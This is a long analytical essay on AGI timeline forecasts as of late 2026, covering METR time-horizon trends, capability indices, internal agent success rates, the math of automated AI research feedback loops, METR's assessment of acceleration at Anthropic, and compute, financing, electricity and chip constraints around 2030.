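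In a longer series, a few unusual models are less likely to distort the trend. But a longer series also includes years when developers trained models differently, and reasoning models seem to have changed the rate of improvement. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to the January estimates, calculated that models were improving about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Those rates mean doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months, close to the two in the table.

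The same post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been moving compute into reinforcement learning from a very small base, and once reinforcement learning took up a large share of total compute, it could no longer grow faster than the total. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is right, the slowdown hadn't shown up in the measurements by November 2026, though the prediction still has a year to come true.

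Cotra made one of the more careful attempts to choose between the rates. In January 2026 the best measured value was about five hours. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 to allow for the faster recent trend. She gave a 20% chance of a value above about 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's result of a work week is near the top of her range, if results on the new tasks are comparable with those on the old.

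Greenblatt had found some reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant reaching eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached less than half of that, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. Eight hours by August was too early, and Cotra's forecast of 24 hours by December was too low, so a one-year forecast can miss in either direction even if the underlying trend holds.

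Todd thought that if existing trends merely continued, something like AGI and an intelligence explosion would follow in three to four years (2029 to 2030, counting from spring 2026). If the trends accelerated, he thought it could take one to two years (2027 to 2028).

### A steadier measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index, now based on 37 benchmarks, is less erratic than METR's measure. It doesn't run out of hard questions as quickly, because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as models master the old ones. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026.

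Its recent growth rate also depends less on who measures it. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Technology writer Ramez Naam's rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs* is that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% task time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Before April 2024, the index rose about half as fast, which corresponds to a doubling time of eight or nine months. The index therefore supports the faster rate for recent years, and anyone who extrapolates from now on with a seven-month doubling time is predicting that progress will slow most of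 the way back to its old pace.

The translation can miss badly for a single model. Before METR had published a result for Mythos Preview, Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index to predict about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. METR could say only that the first was at least 16 hours, and its 80% value was about half of Todd's figure. (Naam reads it as 4 hours, which is still a third lower.)

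A deeper problem with the index is that its points may not all represent the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, says every other measure of AI progress shares this problem. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that the step from 150 to 151 on a capability index is as large as the step from 125 to 126. Real progress could therefore be speeding up or slowing down even if the index rises in a straight line. METR's measure at least has units that people understand, although a jump from one week to two might be easier or harder than a jump from one minute to two.

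Choosing which models to include raises the same difficulty as choosing years. Anthropic's version of its index has recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth in the earlier years may have been unusually slow. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the lines without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a sudden jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, matched the points quite well.

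### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's main complaint is that all these lines leave out how agents perform in actual work. His essay, from 21 November 2026, compares the lines with records of AI agents working for researchers at OpenAI and Google. He finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from the Epoch index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. The original *AI 2027* projection is more than 100 times too long.

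OpenAI first published monthly success rates by task length in September, covering January to July. Google DeepMind then released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI followed in November with a longer series and a revised method. Naam's own adjusted figure of 16 minutes is more generous than OpenAI's data alone would give, because he allowed for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

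Todd's figures for the projections are less solid. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, a figure he got from the index. When he made the comparison, METR hadn't measured 80% success at that length for any model. His similar projection for Mythos Preview was well above METR's result, so part of the 33-fold gap may come from the difference between two kinds of benchmark estimate.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how METR times people. It uses people with the right general skills, whereas a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. Naam reports estimates that this familiarity could make the researcher up to ten times faster. An agent that completes a ten-hour task by METR's measure might therefore be doing work that would take an OpenAI researcher one hour. Even the full factor of ten leaves a threefold difference at OpenAI. Naam thinks this remains because a benchmark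 needs tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and many real tasks can't be marked that way.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which is the more important claim. A constant gap would delay the dates in the table by a fixed amount. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would add about 20 months at four months per doubling and about three years at seven. Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But if AI improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the delay keeps getting longer.

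OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two bands of task length in March and October. Putting METR's type of curve through the middle of the two bands gives rough values for the 50% and 80% lengths:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at 50% success (rough fit) | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
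| Length at 80% success (rough fit) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time has hardly moved in seven months, as Naam says. At 50% success, the length has doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate. Agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. The fit uses only two points for each month and extends the curve well below two hours for the 80% values, so small errors in OpenAI's percentages could change those values a lot. But the fit suggests that Naam picked the success rate at which the gap grows fastest.

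Which success rate to use depends on the purpose. At the 80% row's pace, AI wouldn't reach tasks that take a work-year until the 2040s. At the 50% row's pace, starting from the real-work figure, it would reach them around the end of 2030. Both dates are much later than mid-2028, but only the 2040s date is much later than the other dates that METR's trend can produce.

OpenAI's data are also an imperfect measure of progress because, as the company warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. The success rates understate the agents' improvement if researchers now give them harder problems, and overstate it if researchers have learned what the agents are good at and avoid giving them other tasks.

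The type of work matters as much as its length. In October the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single task-length figure averages over these differences. An AI that fails at one essential job still needs a person to do it, even if the AI can complete long tasks of other kinds.

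Richard Hanania, a commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, welcomed Naam's evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* he used one of Naam's charts against a critic who had extrapolated METR's results and the Epoch index to very short timelines. The forecasters can reply that they expected a gap, and Naam agrees that *AI 2027* said there could be a significant one. They can also point out that he has little data from Anthropic, whose models seem to be improving fastest. Naam blames Anthropic for not publishing anything as detailed as OpenAI has.

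### From test scores to useful work

METR has acknowledged the problem from the start. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, noted that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

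80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. In the best attempts to measure it, researchers have put AI in charge of simulated vending machines, live events, and a real café and shop, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

If the gap persists, it could explain a date well past 2035 even though benchmark scores keep climbing. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow scenario like this in early 2025. AI keeps improving at neat tasks with clear answers, but these are only part of any job. If they make up half of a researcher's work and AI does them instantly, the other half takes as long as before, so the researcher is only twice as productive. In this scenario, AI is as much a part of everyday life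 by 2035 as the smartphone, and the world is otherwise recognisable.

A gap between benchmark scores and practical use can also close quickly. In 2025, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* cited mathematics as evidence that benchmarks mislead, because models scored highly on FrontierMath but no LLM had produced a peer-reviewed theorem by itself. Since this autumn's proofs, that example gives sceptics little support, at least for work that a computer can check.

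Customer spending is another measure of usefulness, and Todd likes it because revenue is hard to fake. Frontier AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. By October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep their coding agents for three months. They valued these agents even though the agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, presumably because a person who can recognise a bad result can discard it and try again. To run its research without those people, an AI company would need agents that rarely fail or that can recognise their own failures.

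## Could automated AI research bring superintelligence within five years?

AI companies already use their own models to build the next ones, and better models help more. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and much of the argument about superintelligence by 2030 is over which effect is stronger. If AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and AI could become far more capable in a year or two, even without more chips. If the help grows more slowly, AI still makes its developers faster, but the boost fades unless they keep adding people or compute.

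### How AI takes over the work

The automation of AI research began with coding. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used this figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers now work (Kwa 2026). Alphabet reports that AI generates half of all new code at Google.

Fast coding is of limited use if a person still has to start and watch every experiment. The next step is for agents to launch a training run, notice when something has gone wrong, fix it and carry on overnight. OpenAI's October figures showed that its agents were mostly reliable at monitoring runs but usually failed to launch them.

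After that, AI has to choose the experiments. Chips are scarce, so a researcher whose ideas work one time in ten gets twice as much from them as one whose ideas work one time in twenty. AI doesn't yet choose well enough. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

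An AI that could do all of this as well as the best people would be a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Anthropic tries to track how close its models are to this, and in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, so the percentages are hard to trust, though the increase is probably real. Todd extrapolated from the company's figures and projected that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this extrapolation as one of several methods that give similar dates.

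The feedback loop is complete when automated researchers train a successor that is better at research than they are. If the successor also needs less computing power, the company can run more copies of it on the same chips. In practice the steps overlap, since AI already speeds up the development of the next Claude while people at Anthropic still direct the research.

### Does each improvement come sooner than the last?

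Economists who study this loop use a number called r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality means how much a company gets out of a given amount of compute, so it doubles when a new training method reaches the same ability with half the compute. Suppose researchers have put 1,000 years of work into AI software. If another 1,000 years of work would double its quality twice, r is 2. If that work would multiply its quality by only about 1.6, r is 0.7.

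Now suppose AI does all the research and the company never buys another chip. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month is proportional to software quality. To double quality, the company has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and the company has twice as many researchers to do it:

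time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for this one

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, which is roughly what Davidson's "software-only singularity" requires. If r is below 1, the work gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Five doublings in all | Ten doublings in all |
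|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 59 months | 27 years |
| 0.4 | 17 months | 49 years | About 9,000 years |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient, and ten make it about 1,000 times as efficient. Nobody knows how many it takes to get from an automated researcher to superintelligence. If it takes about five, the loop could reach superintelligence in five years even with r at 0.7. If it takes ten, r has to be at least 1 to meet the same deadline.

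The highest and lowest values of r in the table come from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

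The range of 14 months to 49 years is too wide to rule out much, because both halves of the calculation are hard to measure. Companies rarely publish how much effort went into a method or exactly how much it saved. They also hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it's hard to tell which produced the past improvements. That matters because the loop adds only researchers. Even a good estimate from the past might not last, since r should fall as software approaches its physical limit, whatever that is.

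### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November, outsiders had to judge the loop mostly from public models and the companies' own claims. Then METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

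Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was less certain about work with no clear measure of success.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its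 competitors' models are.

Adding results from three unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. The three models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could make that argument from the public models alone.

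METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It saw Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that training compute hadn't begun to grow faster, so the simpler explanation, a move to much bigger models, didn't seem to fit. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and seldom did it alone.

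Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish admitted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report wouldn't have settled the matter.

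Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up its work. The public version of its August risk report acknowledged a large speed-up, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and added that the company might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its models are building their own successors, but a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to keep the higher estimate private.

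Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

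### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the researchers

The AI Futures Project and Cotra both think a doubling matters more than it sounds. Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find ways to get more out of each unit of compute. Suppose each contributed half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For the overall rate of progress to double from 1 to 2, software's contribution would have to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. If software had contributed two-thirds of past progress, it would need to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

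Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, in a standard economic formula:

research output = √labour × √experiment compute

If only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the factor by which software progress grows, so tripling software progress takes nine times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so maintaining the same rate takes more labour every month. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, AI must now be multiplying Anthropic's research labour by about ten. She compares this to giving researchers ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because they would get in each other's way.

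Ten is a rough figure. With the half-and-half split and without the last adjustment, METR's low figure of 1.3 would require about 2.6 times as much labour, and its high figure of 3 would require 25 times as much. The calculation is more useful for showing how steeply the required labour rises than for estimating the amount. Going from twice the old pace to four times would raise the requirement from 9 times the labour to 49 times.

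The steepness supports both sides. It makes today's speed-up more impressive, since AI must be helping a great deal to produce it, but it also makes another speed-up harder to get unless AI's help keeps growing at the same rapid rate. Cotra thinks the naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

### From one report to a forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project adjusted METR's estimate of a doubling to exclude the part that wasn't due to AI, and concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index gives 1.72, nearly the same number.) In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. METR's report was their largest single reason, though they had others.

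They used several methods to forecast the date:

| Method | What it assumes | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Claude takes over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
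| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index brings a larger speed-up than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | There is a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's own model | AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be. The labour and automation methods both depend on Anthropic's assessments of itself, and several others depend on the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, most of these dates are too early. They could also be too late, since the taste, labour and automation methods leave out any extra speed from further automation.

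The forecasters got the February 2027 date by discarding the futures in their model in which AI wasn't yet speeding progress up by 1.7 times, then looking at when a SAR arrived in the rest. This removed nearly all of the futures. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of about 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution grew less abruptly in the futures that remained.

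Futures that survive such a severe filter may be strange in other ways as well, so a date based on them deserves less trust than the model's ordinary results. The filter also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose someone gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and thinks METR would report one 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, that person should believe in it with a probability of

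(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2, or 20%.

Someone who trusted the old model would therefore still doubt METR. The forecasters evidently didn't trust the model that much, and were already looking for what had gone wrong with it. Greenblatt was surprised too, having expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This is the least supported of their November forecasts, because most of the simple methods don't forecast anything beyond a SAR. To forecast TED-AI, they needed either the project's own model, which had just been badly wrong about the pace of automation, or Davidson's, which assumes a software-only singularity.

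Suppose a SAR arrives at the end of 2027, the first doubling then takes six months, and superintelligence takes five doublings. Based on the earlier table, superintelligence would arrive in spring 2029 if r is 2 and in late 2032 if r is 0.7. So a forecaster can accept the argument that a SAR will arrive in 2027 and still expect superintelligence to arrive after the five-year deadline.

### Will the chips run out?

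An engineer who works several times faster can write and debug an experiment in hours, but running it still takes time on a cluster of chips. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster labour just shifts the bottleneck to the hardware. He also objects to treating practical gains from better tools as frictionless self-improvement.

The shortage can change the answer completely. In the simple model, twice as many AI researchers meant twice the research. If research depends equally on labour and experiment compute, and the company's chips are fixed, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.4 times as much. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and r has to be above 2 for the loop to speed up. With r at 1.2, the median estimate, the loop would slow down. (Some estimates of r already allow for scarce compute,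 and they shouldn't have the same penalty applied twice.)

A more efficient training method also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which partly offsets this. Better research taste helps too, because fewer runs are wasted. METR saw no evidence that experiment compute, training compute, data or a lack of new ideas would hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

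O'Shei's objection is stronger against an intelligence explosion than against the speed-up so far. Anthropic has already doubled its pace, if METR is right, without faster growth in training compute. A compute shortage would appear later, when researchers have far more ideas than they can test, so twelve months without a bottleneck doesn't rule one out over five years.

### Taste and the work that stays slow

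Better taste relieves the shortage only if AI acquires it. AI's taste is the least directly measured part of the forecast. In the median surviving future in the AI Futures Project's model, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Yet when models designed AI tests for METR's staff that autumn, the staff judged none of them useful, a worse result than one would expect from a median researcher. The tests may not have been a fair sample of a researcher's work. The usual reply is Patel's argument from mathematics, that a model able to try thousands of small ideas may not need to choose them very well. That argument is weaker when each try uses expensive chips.

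Some of researchers' work may not get faster at all, such as attending meetings, waiting for other teams and deciding what the company should work on. If tasks that now take a tenth of their time don't get faster, AI can't make them more than ten times as fast overall, even if it does everything else instantly. Cotra's tenfold estimate can therefore be right only if such tasks take up no more than a tenth of researchers' time now.

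Kwa approached this limit from the opposite direction, using the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code to infer something about the rest of the job. In one case he discusses with a reader, coding used to take half a researcher's time, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Instant coding would free that half for the other work, so the researcher could at most double the output of both. Anthropic's code went up eightfold, so either coding used to take seven-eighths of the time or extra code can replace some of the other work. Under all the models Kwa tried, coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

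His result requires the new code to be as good and as concise as the old. AI can produce long-winded code very cheaply, and people now write programs that nobody would have bothered with in 2023, so the real increase in useful code is probably below eightfold. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. (Kwa added that Claude had checked the mathematics, but that no second human had.)

This kind of limit also applies only while people do the slow part. A company with a SAR wouldn't need most of the meetings, but it would still have to wait for training runs and new chips.

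### How far to trust the people being measured

Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The figure is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but this is weak support because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. METR called the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports. Staff answered them with little effort, and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

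METR had reasons to be wary of self-reports. In its 2025 trial, developers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Then in May 2026 METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its February models couldn't automate research. METR criticised the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". So Anthropic's staff surveys have been poor evidence, first that the danger was low and now that the speed-up is huge.

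Better experiments would help, but they're getting harder to run. METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models appeared to speed developers up, and that its trial method was no longer reliable.

The central estimate of a doubling holds despite this objection because it comes largely from benchmark scores. The objection does undermine the AI Futures Project's labour-uplift method, which relies on the unreliable self-reports. That method gives the latest of the project's dates, mid-2028, so dropping it would make the forecast a little earlier.

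If Naam is right that agents improve more slowly at real research work than on benchmarks, AECI overstates the acceleration. METR listed this as a reason its estimate might be too high. It also found reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and that AECI had sometimes understated real-world effects.

### Would revenue show it?

If AI were improving twice as fast, one might expect customers to notice, so slowing revenue growth would suggest that the progress was mostly in the scores. In early 2026, revenue growth was accelerating, and Todd estimated it at eightfold a year. It was still near that rate in July.

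A later slowdown in revenue growth would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's best models were unreleased, so they earned no revenue. A company that expected automated research to speed up AI progress might also keep more of its chips for research instead of selling access to customers, so its revenue growth could slow just as its research sped up. Revenue is good evidence of whether models are useful, but it's a delayed and indirect measure of how quickly they are improving.

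### A loop that still needs feeding

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback between AI and AI research was not yet self-sustaining. METR's report, published two months later with newer data, doesn't contradict them. A doubled pace shows that AI is contributing a lot now, but r measures whether that contribution would keep growing if Anthropic stopped buying chips, which no company has tried.

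Automated AI research could bring superintelligence within five years even if the loop does not sustain itself. If Anthropic kept its present pace without speeding up further, by the end of 2031 it would have made about ten years of progress at the old rate. On that assumption, a forecaster who expected superintelligence in 2036 on the old trend would now expect it about five years sooner. This is a much more modest forecast than an intelligence explosion, and it requires only some of the same evidence. But to keep its present pace, the company would need increasing help from AI, because the remaining ideas get harder, and its chip supply would have to keep growing as fast as it has so far.

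## Why might progress slow around 2030?

AI's chip supply probably can't keep growing at its recent pace for more than a few years. Since 2020, developers have increased the compute used for the largest language models about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 625, which would be expensive but conceivable. Nine more years, to the end of 2035, would multiply it by about two million.

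In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, 80,000 Hours uses this to argue that AGI is more likely to arrive before about 2030 than in the five years after. Its reason is that developers are most likely to reach a new ability while compute and research effort are growing fastest.

Suppose nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, and each tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months. If growth then falls to 50% a year, the next tenfold increase takes almost six years. The chance of AGI in any given year falls to about a quarter of what it was, even if nobody has learned anything new about how hard AGI is.

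80,000 Hours expects AI progress to slow between 2028 and 2032 unless AI is good enough by then to pay for and carry out much of its own further development.

### Taking a bigger share

Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Developers made up much of the difference by giving their largest training runs a bigger share of the world's chips, but they can't increase that share indefinitely.

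In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI found no compelling reason why the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and power couldn't continue to 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times the compute of 2025's largest. But the report's figures suggest that training compute couldn't keep growing this fast for much longer. In 2025, a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. If that capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, as the report projects, it will be about 64 times larger by 2030, and a run with 1,000 times the compute would use nearly 40% of it. At the same growth rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world within another two years, unless companies let runs take longer.

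The leading companies as a group have a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs together used less than half. They can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for a while by outbidding other buyers. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the total.

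### Money and electricity

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend about $770 billion on capital investment this year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Once the leading labs can no longer grow by taking a larger share of total compute, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

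Analysts disagree about whether money is already short. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information called capital the main bottleneck. It cited a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and wrote that the total investment could approach $7 trillion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, which would bring the total to $7.8 trillion. Epoch AI and The Information could both be right, since lenders willing to finance Anthropic's next data centres may still be unwilling to lend $7 trillion. 80,000 Hours calculates that on current trends AI revenue would reach trillions of dollars within one to three years, which could cover much of the cost.

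Electricity is already in short supply. In April, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) quoted a cloud company's chief executive saying that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. If the trend continued, the largest training run would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, and only the largest power plants generate that much. Companies can spread a run over several sites, or build their own gas plants or solar farms with batteries.

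80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 even if chip sales hold steady. Another tenfold increase in their electricity use would bring that to 40%. The main difficulty would be waiting for permits, skilled workers and many new power plants. Price matters less, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model and AI companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

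### Chips and memory

Chip production may be the hardest limit to get around. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the world's leading AI chips. These already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, so that share can double only once more. After that, growth depends on building new chip factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced ones.

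Even working flat out, ASML might make only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, the compute available for AI grows by

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or a little over 50% a year.

80,000 Hours thinks progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. The 30% figure for chip improvement may be too cautious, since Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Using that figure instead gives growth of nearly 80% a year, although performance per dollar isn't quite the same as performance per chip.

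According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, after spending about $150 billion over five years. Customers were still asking for more.

When companies run models rather than train them, memory can run short before computing power does. To produce each token (a word fragment), a chip has to read the model's numbers and a stored record of the conversation so far, and an agent working on a long task builds up a very long record. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that if the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 all ran one large model, they could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the long ones typical of agents. The speed at which the world's AI chips can read memory is growing 4.1-fold a year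 and their computing power 3.4-fold, so memory should gradually become less of a bottleneck.

### Data and researchers

Developers could run out of public human-written text before 2030, and possibly before 2027, according to *AI in 2030*. They can also train on images and video, or on data generated by models. For example, a developer can give a model 100,000 maths problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. The Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have generated trillions of tokens for its R1 model from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems.

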